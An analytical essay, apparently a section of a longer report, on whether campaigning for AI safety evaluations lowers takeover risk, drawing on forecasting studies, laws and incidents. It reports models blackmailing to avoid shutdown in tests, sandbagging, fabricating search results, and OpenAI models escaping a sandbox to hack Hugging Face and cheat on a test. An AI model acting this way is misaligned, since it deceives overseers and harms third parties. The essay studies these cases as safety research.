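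When a trial is not possible, researchers can use a computer simulation to estimate what would have happened under different choices. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, did this in its FOCUS programme (*Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings*). It wanted better answers to questions analysts ask after a failure, such as whether considering more hypotheses would have prevented it. According to IARPA, nobody had systematically studied how to improve this kind of reasoning, and research in several fields had found that best practices based on experience are generally ineffective.

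The programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. An experimenter can rerun a simulation from a chosen moment with one action changed. If chance plays a part, the experimenter can run it many times with and without the change, and score forecasters against the difference in outcomes.

According to IARPA's summary, FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly. The summary includes no accuracy figures, so it does not show how often analysts got the direction of an effect right or how far off their estimates of its size were.

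Even if people scored well in simulations, two problems would remain. The designers of a simulation decide what causes what, and people may learn those rules without getting better at judging governments and companies. Simulations also can't easily test tiny effects. About 13,000 runs with an action and as many without it would usually be enough to detect a fall in risk from 10% to 9%, but detecting the campaign's effect would take hundreds of trillions of runs.

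### When a conditional forecast has the wrong sign

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a takeover if a law passes and the chance if it doesn't. The difference between these forecasts does not generally equal the law's effect, because the worlds in which the law passes may differ in other ways from the worlds in which it fails.

Suppose that a government is considering a law that would require the advocate's evaluation. There is a 20% chance of a scare, in which an AI system does something alarming in public. A scare makes the law much more likely to pass, but it is also a sign that AI systems are dangerous. With invented figures:

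- If there is a scare, the law passes 80% of the time. The risk of takeover is then 30% without the law and 24% with it.
- If there is no scare, the law passes 5% of the time. The risk is then 5% without the law and 4% with it.

The law therefore cuts the risk by a fifth whether or not there is a scare. The table shows what happens in 10,000 such worlds.

| | Worlds | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
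| Scare, law passes | 1,600 | 384 | 24% |
| Scare, law fails | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| No scare, law passes | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| No scare, law fails | 7,600 | 380 | 5% |
| All worlds where the law passes | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| All worlds where the law fails | 8,000 | 500 | 6.25% |

Passing the law in every world would lower the overall risk of takeover from 10% to 8%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still give a 20% chance of takeover if the law passes and 6.25% if it fails. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but anyone who subtracted one from the other to decide whether to support the law would wrongly conclude that it adds almost 14 percentage points to the risk.

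Forecasters can correct for the scare by forecasting separately for worlds with and without one. Comparing 24% with 30%, or 4% with 5%, gives the right sign for the law's effect. But they would have to do the same for everything else that affects both the law and the risk, such as the competence of the government or the speed of AI progress, and they may miss some of these factors.

Decision markets have the same problem. People bet on the outcome under each option, the organisers cancel the bets on the options not chosen, and the decision maker uses the prices as a guide. If people traded before anyone knew whether there would be a scare, a bet that pays a dollar on takeover would trade at about 20 cents if it applies only when the law passes, and six cents if it applies only when the law fails. The bias would shrink if trading continued up to the vote and traders knew everything the legislators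 knew, because they would then learn nothing new about the danger from the law's passage. But legislators often have private information, and traders who correctly bet on a takeover would be unlikely to collect their winnings.

Deciding by lottery whether the law passed would remove the bias, because a scare would then be equally common in both groups of worlds. The conditional forecasts would be 8% and 10%. Legislatures are unlikely to agree to this, but an advocate could toss a coin to decide whether to campaign, and ask forecasters for the risk of takeover after heads and after tails. The difference between the two forecasts would be the campaign's true effect. With the earlier best guesses for *p* and *c*, that difference would be one in 20 million, far smaller than the differences that even superforecasters have shown they can detect.

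A forecaster's *p* and *c* can therefore be checked against their estimates of takeover risk with and without the campaign only if both estimates are about what the campaign would cause. Published conditional forecasts about AI risk can be misread in the same way.

### How much of this skill carries over

Unlike *p* and *c*, the effects in the trials behind Otis's figures were large enough to measure, mostly appeared quickly, and came from kinds of programmes that researchers had tried before, so the figures may not apply to the campaign. If they did, an advocate's judgement that *p* exceeds *c* would be right about two times in three, and the average judgement of 30 experts about six times in seven, which would be enough to act on if nothing else were at stake.

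Another difference is that forecasters in Otis's study usually had to judge which policy would help more, because researchers had tested policies they hoped would work. The advocate needs to know whether the campaign will help or harm. Large backfires are rare in trials, so forecasters get little practice at predicting them, and someone who always predicted a benefit would usually look skilful.

People's optimism makes this worse. Evans and colleagues also looked at forecasts of whether repeating a published study would confirm its finding. The forecasts averaged about 55%, but only 42% of the findings were confirmed. If an advocate estimated *q* at two thirds and was too high by the same 13 points, the true value would be about 54%. The campaign would still do more good than harm in expectation, but its expected effect, which is proportional to 2*q* − 1, would be almost 80% smaller. If the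 estimate were 60%, the true value would be below one half, and the campaign would do more harm than good in expectation.

The right correction for optimism depends on the form it takes. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. Shrinking a forecast towards zero doesn't change its sign, and is the right correction if people exaggerate every effect by the same proportion. If they add roughly the same amount to every forecast, as they nearly did in the Pakistani trial, the right correction is to subtract that amount, which can turn a small predicted benefit into a predicted harm. The advocate has no past results on takeover to show which correction is right.

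Some earlier steps in the chain are closer to what researchers have tested. In a study listed among the Social Science Prediction Platform's *example uses*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos asked experts how often governments adopt the findings of their own trials. The experts' forecast of the overall adoption rate did not differ significantly from the actual rate, but they were less consistent when predicting how adoption depended on the size or statistical significance of the effect. An advocate might similarly predict accurately how often companies adopt new safety tests, but misjudge how much a campaign or an alarming test result would change a company's behavior.

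## What forecasters say about AI catastrophe and what would reduce it

Researchers have asked several panels of forecasters how likely an AI catastrophe is, and how much that likelihood would change if governments passed certain laws or evaluators made certain discoveries. No published panel has estimated *p* and *c* for a single campaign. Most of the existing forecasts concern human extinction or mass deaths, which are not quite the same as takeover, because AI systems could seize control and leave most people alive, or people could use AI to kill millions without any takeover.

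### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasters can't be paid in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded them for predicting one another's answers.

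The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures very close to zero.

Four months of discussion moved neither side much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These believers also overestimated how worried other participants were. An advocate who estimates *p* and *c* is even less likely to be embarrassed, since no future event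 will show whether the estimates were right.

The eightfold gap between the medians matters to the advocate if a safety measure removes a share of whatever risk there is, as many probably do. If a measure removes a tenth of the risk, the benefit is 0.3 percentage points on the experts' median and 0.038 points on the superforecasters'. The advocate would then need to know who is right about the overall risk to judge the size of the effect, though not its sign. If a measure instead removes a fixed amount of risk, the background risk cancels out of *p* − *c* and the gap doesn't matter.

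### Why accuracy did not settle the dispute

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

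| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat simply predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Those predictions did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat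 predicting that trends would continue.

The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The researchers had also hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. If the most accurate quarter of participants had mostly put the risk of extinction near 3%, or mostly near zero, other people would have had some reason to adopt that estimate.

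This makes it harder to choose between estimates of *p* and *c* by looking at the forecasters' records. Those records could not even single out one view of the total risk of AI extinction, which participants had discussed for months. Skill at short-range questions may still be useful for longer-range ones, because thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, and rough measurement pulls any correlation towards zero. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts 9%.

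### What would change each side's mind

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a more intensive exercise with 22 people. Eleven were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff at the project's funder or by people in the effective altruism movement. The other 11 were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The definition covered extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

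Participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. The best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average. Finding such a model would raise the sceptics' median forecast tenfold, but only to 1%, and they gave that finding a 1% chance. If evaluators found no such model, the worried group's median would still be about 23%.

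For the campaign, this is some evidence that alarming test results can influence people whom theory has not persuaded. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps but said a real demonstration would change their minds. But people may not react as they predict, and company executives and officials may react differently from superforecasters.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of catastrophe if each of about three dozen events happened and if it did not. The next table lists the median estimates for the events most relevant to the advocate's decision.

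| Event by 2030 | Worried group: if it happens / if not | Sceptics: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Governments require tests before deployment | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| New AI regulation | 18% / 27.8% | 0.10% / 0.14% |
| Six-month pause in AI development | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| Fall in AI investment | 10% / 25.8% | 0.05% / 0.11% |
| Public concern about AI | 25% / 20.5% | 0.13% / 0.12% |

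The row on required tests is the closest any of these studies comes to the advocate's campaign, and its results are not very encouraging. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each person would expect to learn about the risk from the answer to each question. For required tests, the median was zero in both groups. Since the amount can't be negative, at least half of each group would have learned nothing about the risk from finding out whether governments required tests.

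These are conditional forecasts, though, and Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered what an event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause. The answers on required tests could therefore hide a real benefit. The same problem may explain the row on public concern, where the group's median is higher if that concern materialises than if it doesn't. Yet three of the six worried participants who lowered their overall estimates during the project said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk.

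The two groups' medians also move in the same direction for regulation, a pause and a fall in investment, although their risk estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. Given regulation, the median risk is about a third lower in both groups, a fall of almost ten percentage points for the worried group and 0.04 points for the sceptics. Because each group had only 11 people and the forecasts may not reflect causal effects, this is only weak evidence that people can agree about the direction of an effect while disagreeing enormously about its size. But it is consistent with the key-pressing experiment, where people who misjudged the overall level of the scores still ranked the treatments well.

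Some of the most informative questions for each group were about whether its own peers would change their minds. The sceptics' median forecast would be 1% if superforecasters in general changed their minds and 0.02% if they didn't. The worried group's would be 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds and 32% if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mainly expect their peers to change their minds for good reasons. If so, deferring to peers is sensible, but it also makes 11 similar forecasts much weaker evidence than 11 independent ones.

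The groups differed less over longer periods. The worried group put the chance of some severe harm from AI within a thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450. Someone who shares the sceptics' timetable should therefore think a test introduced this decade is less likely to be the one that matters, whatever they think of tests in general.

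### A puzzling answer about warning shots

For the institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change people's estimates of AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then forecast each event and said how it would change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions that would have answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. "Informative" here refers to how much the superforecasters expected the answers to change their estimates, not whether the changes would make those estimates more accurate.

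In a smaller survey, experts' average estimate of extinction risk was 17%. One question described a warning shot in which AI systems took away many people's rights or access to essential services, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. On average, the experts would multiply their estimate by 1.9 if this happened by 2030, which would bring the 17% to about 32%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that such an event would be a sign that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting, and couldn't see why the experts were so sure that the bad news would outweigh the response.

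The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that people might respond less strongly to lost rights than to deaths. They also pointed to the 2023 exercise, in which the worried group had considered escalating warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. In the version of the question they had in mind, the group's median was 17% if the events happened and 23% if they didn't. But in a second version, the same group's median was 37% if the events happened and 23% if they didn't.

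Three questions, put to two small groups of people with similar views, produced two answers in one direction and one in the other. The difference may come partly from the wording, since different disasters could provoke different responses. Neither an advocate who expects the new test to work by producing a public scare nor a critic can cite these experts on whether scares reduce the risk, because the forecasts don't separate what a scare would cause from what it would reveal about the existing risk.

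One person can also dominate an average in groups this small. The superforecasters would have multiplied their estimates by 13 on average after the same warning shot, but almost all of that increase came from one of the eight, who would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the others would have changed theirs little or not at all.

### How much safeguards might reduce biological risk

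The nearest thing to a forecast of a policy's effect on catastrophe comes from biology. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, the institute reported on a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave these answers:

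| Assumption | Chance in one year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the combined safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

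This comparison is easier to interpret as cause and effect than the ones about AI regulation, because the experts assumed the same dangerous AI ability with and without the safeguards. Based on the median forecasts, the safeguards would lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, which is about nine-tenths of the risk added by the AI ability.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model, historical cases and expert judgement to estimate risk from test results. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the model estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with an expected 12,000 more deaths a year. This rise is the same size as the fall that the institute's experts expected from safeguards, but the two figures concern different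 events, so they do not confirm each other.

An advocate for the safeguards can't claim the whole 0.85 points. Let *u* be the chance that the campaign brings in safeguards that would otherwise be missing, *v* the chance that it blocks safeguards that would otherwise be in place, and *E* the amount by which the safeguards lower the risk. Then:

- fall in risk due to the campaign = (*u* − *v*) × *E* + the campaign's other effects

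If *u* exceeds *v* by one in 100,000, an invented figure, the first term is 8.5 in 100 million a year. If a similar change in risk amounts to 12,000 deaths a year, that is about one life saved every eight years. The experts' forecasts help estimate only *E*. The advocate still has to judge whether the campaign is more likely to win the safeguards or to discredit them, and whether someone else would have won them anyway.

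Side effects also matter more for a single advocate than for the policy as a whole. A side effect that raised the yearly risk by one in 10 million would be tiny compared with a fall of 0.85 points, but larger than this advocate's whole expected contribution. So even if a policy is good, campaigning for it may not be. The policy's being good is still a strong reason to think the campaigning is good if the likely side effects depend on whether the campaign succeeds.

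For the AI evaluation, *E* itself is uncertain. Biologists know how someone might order dangerous DNA and how screening could stop the order, but AI researchers have far less experience of how a test of whether an AI is hiding something would affect an AI takeover.

### What happened when some answers came in

Most participants in the biology study thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. The forecast risk if AI reached that level was 1.5%, five times the baseline.

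Later that year the institute surveyed 77 people about a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median estimate of the yearly risk was again 0.3%, although AI had already passed the virology test. This survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, which should have raised the estimate if anything. The panels were different, and the later one may have expected better safeguards or given less weight to the virology test. But the first panel's conditional forecast would have been wrong by a factor of five as a prediction of what experts would believe once AI passed the test.

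The trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The median forecaster expected 12% of those with only the internet to complete all three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

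After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters also estimated the risk if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and the median was 0.7%. They clearly thought the trial was relevant, but it measured only one step towards an epidemic, and a large surprise about that step would change their estimate of the final risk only modestly.

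Their estimates of outbreak risk also covered a much narrower range the second time. In the first survey, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The forecasters had since seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group. Even so, they agreed more than forecasters did after months of arguing about AI extinction, possibly because this time there was a measurement to discuss.

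### Newer panels

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a standing panel of 339 experts who make regular forecasts about AI. In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

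| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. This causal claim supports campaigns that give people more time. The two groups disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a disaster on this scale, which is the same dispute as the one about warning shots.

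The panel's median expert and median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction is close to a step in the advocate's chain. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, although this didn't count as such a restriction because the company had already released them. Since restrictions are no longer a remote possibility, it is more plausible that a bad test result would stop a release, but also that a government would have stopped it without this advocate's test.

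A different group of researchers surveyed 272 experts with the Delphi method and published the results in June 2026. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. According to the University of Queensland (2026), only five kinds would remain at that level if governments and companies took pragmatic measures. So this panel also expected safety measures, taken together, to help a great deal.

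The Delphi panel's definition of catastrophe was much broader than extinction and included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Its answers are still hard to reconcile with those of the standing panel, which gave at most a one-in-four chance that AI would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2031. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, and the Delphi panel counted some harms that the standing panel did not, but part of the gap probably arises because people give a higher total when they judge 24 dangers one at a time than when they judge them all at once.

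### Whether the numbers are worth having

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such forecasts of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to cite the frequency of similar events, but nothing is similar enough to extinction from AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI progress and how governments will respond to it. The third is personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

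Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can justify trusting a forecaster's judgement about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never says less than 1%. It would take about 100 million forecasts to tell which is better from their logarithmic scores, and about a trillion from their Brier scores. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting, and because an unsure forecaster loses more by guessing too low than too high.

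Much of this holds up against the institute's own studies. The 2025 scoring did not show whom to trust, and the 2023 exercise traced much of the disagreement to general assumptions, such as how quickly the world usually changes. Karger and colleagues themselves acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict unprecedented events.

Karger argued in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that stating numbers gives people a common starting point. Readers can see that they are much more or less worried than the panel and look for the reason, whereas without numbers it is harder to discuss disagreements about policy. The 2023 exercise supports him, because two groups that seemed to disagree about whether AI is dangerous turned out to disagree largely about when the danger would arrive, and several sceptics said that a 1% risk was already high enough to demand action. But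 comparing numbers can reveal a disagreement without showing who is right, and an advocate needs to know who is right to judge whether *p* exceeds *c*.

Narayanan and Kapoor aim their argument at governments, which owe citizens a justification when they restrict freedom, and they allow that forecasts may help private decision makers. An advocate is a private decision maker but wants companies or governments to act, so a private estimate may be enough to choose a campaign but not to win it. Narayanan co-wrote the standing panel's founding paper, which is consistent with his argument because he and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which people can check.

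Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice also depends on judging the direction of a policy's effect, since they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that someone who thinks the probabilities are unknowable can't be confident that restrictions raise them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the direction of an effect is sometimes clear when its size is not. An advocate for the evaluation can say the same, and each side then has to defend its view of the direction with reasons about how companies and governments behave.

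## What evaluations and AI safety advocacy have done so far

In 2023, tests for dangerous AI abilities were mostly research projects. By late 2026, three American states had passed laws about such tests, the leading American developers had agreed to let the government test models before release, and one company's test had led to a break-in at another company. Nobody can identify an AI takeover that any of this prevented or caused, but the record shows which steps toward either outcome have happened, and occasionally why.

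### The case for evaluations in 2023

A researcher building such tests argued for them in a 2023 talk. A company might release a model capable of catastrophe because it wrongly thought the model was safe, or because it knew the risk but expected a competitor to do something just as dangerous. A reliable test would correct the mistake. It would also ease the competitive pressure, because companies could agree beforehand what precautions to take once a model reached a certain threshold. The researcher hoped this might provide about an extra year at a time when models were very capable.

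The researcher's team was testing whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable public models, was far from able to do this. On one task it searched a file, found nothing, and wrote a summary of matches it had made up. The researcher already worried that publishing such scores would tempt people to raise them, so the team planned to keep its techniques private by default.

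Another writer that year imagined a success in detail. In the story, a test catches a deceptive model in the middle of training in 2027, the developer pauses, and a takeover that would otherwise have happened does not. The writer then guessed the chance of each way the story could fail, assuming it had not failed earlier:

- nobody develops useful tests: 25%
- companies do not adopt them: 10%
- weaker standards crowd them out: 10%
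- companies train models to pass without fixing the underlying problem: 18%
- the tests speed up AI progress enough to do harm overall: 2%
- companies see a bad result and carry on, or become less careful: 20%

Together these leave a 39% chance of success, though the writer called them wild guesses. The last item combines companies that ignore a bad result, which changes nothing, with companies that become less careful, which adds to the causation probability *c*. So even someone looking for failures did not estimate *c*.

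### How early the warnings come

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Testers never know whether they have got the best possible performance out of a model. On one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

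The warning may also come too late. Companies look for milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that both could appear at once. A test just before release is too late if the model gets out of control during training or internal use. A model that is good at hiding might also recognise a test of that ability and do badly on purpose.

Tight budgets could delay a warning too. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated a tester who wants to know when AI can do tasks that take a person about two weeks. In the simulation, the length of task that AI can manage doubles every seven months, longer tasks cost more to run, and a tester with little money drops the hardest ones. If the tester uses the usual score, a weighted sum of success rates, they detect that AI has reached the threshold late or never. If they use a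 score that fits a curve to success at different task lengths, the delay disappears even on a small budget. A campaign for more testing money could therefore bring a warning forward, although a better scoring method might do the same at lower cost.

Tests have revealed dangerous abilities. There is no evidence yet on whether they would reveal an AI's ability to take over while people could still act.

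### Laws and company policies

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), they must publish their plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their safety assessments before each release and report serious incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

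New York's law requires detailed testing procedures that cover the risk of a model evading its developer's control, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains. Illinois added the first requirement for yearly audits by independent third parties, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 assessments.

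| Measure | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published risk plans, assessment results and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Detailed testing procedures |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yearly independent audits |
| Federal executive order | Signed June 2026 | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release |

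These laws mostly require companies to test and disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving officials the power to check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy. A bad test result stops a release mainly if the company's own policy requires it, or if publicity makes the release too embarrassing.

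Singer and colleagues also say that California's law inspired the ones in New York and Illinois, so a campaign that wins in one state may have effects in others. The companies have responded, at least in writing. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' requirements. It is harder to tell whether the laws have made any company test more carefully, because the strictest requirements are new and the companies were already testing.

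### Releases that changed

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it, saying it was too dangerous, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The company says the model has found thousands of software vulnerabilities. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions the pause only briefly.

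These cases show that what developers see before a release can change what they do, but they are much weaker evidence that campaigning does. Both companies were watching their own models and had commercial reasons to avoid a disaster. Ordinary use would probably have revealed that a model could find thousands of vulnerabilities. To credit a campaign, someone would have to show that the company would have missed or ignored the danger without a test that the campaigners had secured.

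Mythos also seems to have influenced the government. Tom's Hardware cites reports that it prompted the White House to consider compulsory reviews before release. A critic of evaluation work had predicted that model releases, demonstrations and incidents would do more than tests to make people act, and this episode fits the prediction fairly well. Plain advocacy may have had some influence too. A communications specialist asked people in Washington why politicians had become interested in AI safety, and reported that they overwhelmingly named an open letter from the Center for AI Safety. These answers are reasonable evidence that advocates got politicians' attention, but they don't show that the attention lowered the risk.

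### A good score without a safer model

Anthropic's researchers have directly observed part of the false-reassurance route. One of their tests placed Claude in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on scenarios similar to the test. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour lowered the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%.

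But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misconduct on a separate set of automated checks. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, showed the same pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

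A developer who trained on the advocate's test of hiding could easily get the same result. This would raise the risk of takeover only if the developer also trusted the score and took fewer precautions. Anthropic's researchers did not rely on the score alone, and they found the problem with their other checks. They also found that training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of conversations in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas improved the test score just as much and produced a model that did better on the wider checks.

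### The test that became an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on it. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), no customer data was stolen, and both companies strengthened their safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on an independent assessment of the models' behavior.

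The cause is unusually clear here, since the models broke in to get a better score on that test. It is much less clear whether the test did harm overall. Models with the same abilities might have escaped later, during a less closely watched task, and the incident alarmed companies and officials while the damage was still small. Advocates could reasonably list it as either a harmful effect of testing or a successful early warning.

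### Opposition and weaker rules

Donald Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI testing, which he was due to do on 21 May 2026. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An early draft included a request that developers give access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico. The order Trump signed in June reduced this to up to 30 days. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

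Opponents clearly weakened the order, but that does not show that campaigning left the rules weaker than they would have been without it. The final order still called for more testing than the government had done before. Trump had signed an earlier order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, but New York's governor signed the state's AI law days later, and the Illinois House went on to pass its bill unanimously. Companies that dislike regulation would have lobbied against it even without a safety campaign, so opposition is weak evidence that campaigning backfires.

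Some people who want AI regulation also objected to the executive order on AI testing. When the order seemed to have been abandoned, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI takeover, agreed that its particular regime was probably worse than nothing. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* calls this plausible because the drafters had not thought very hard about the regime. Ball and Kokotajlo disagree about a lot, so their agreement is some evidence, but nobody has shown that their prediction was right.

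### How companies might adjust their spending

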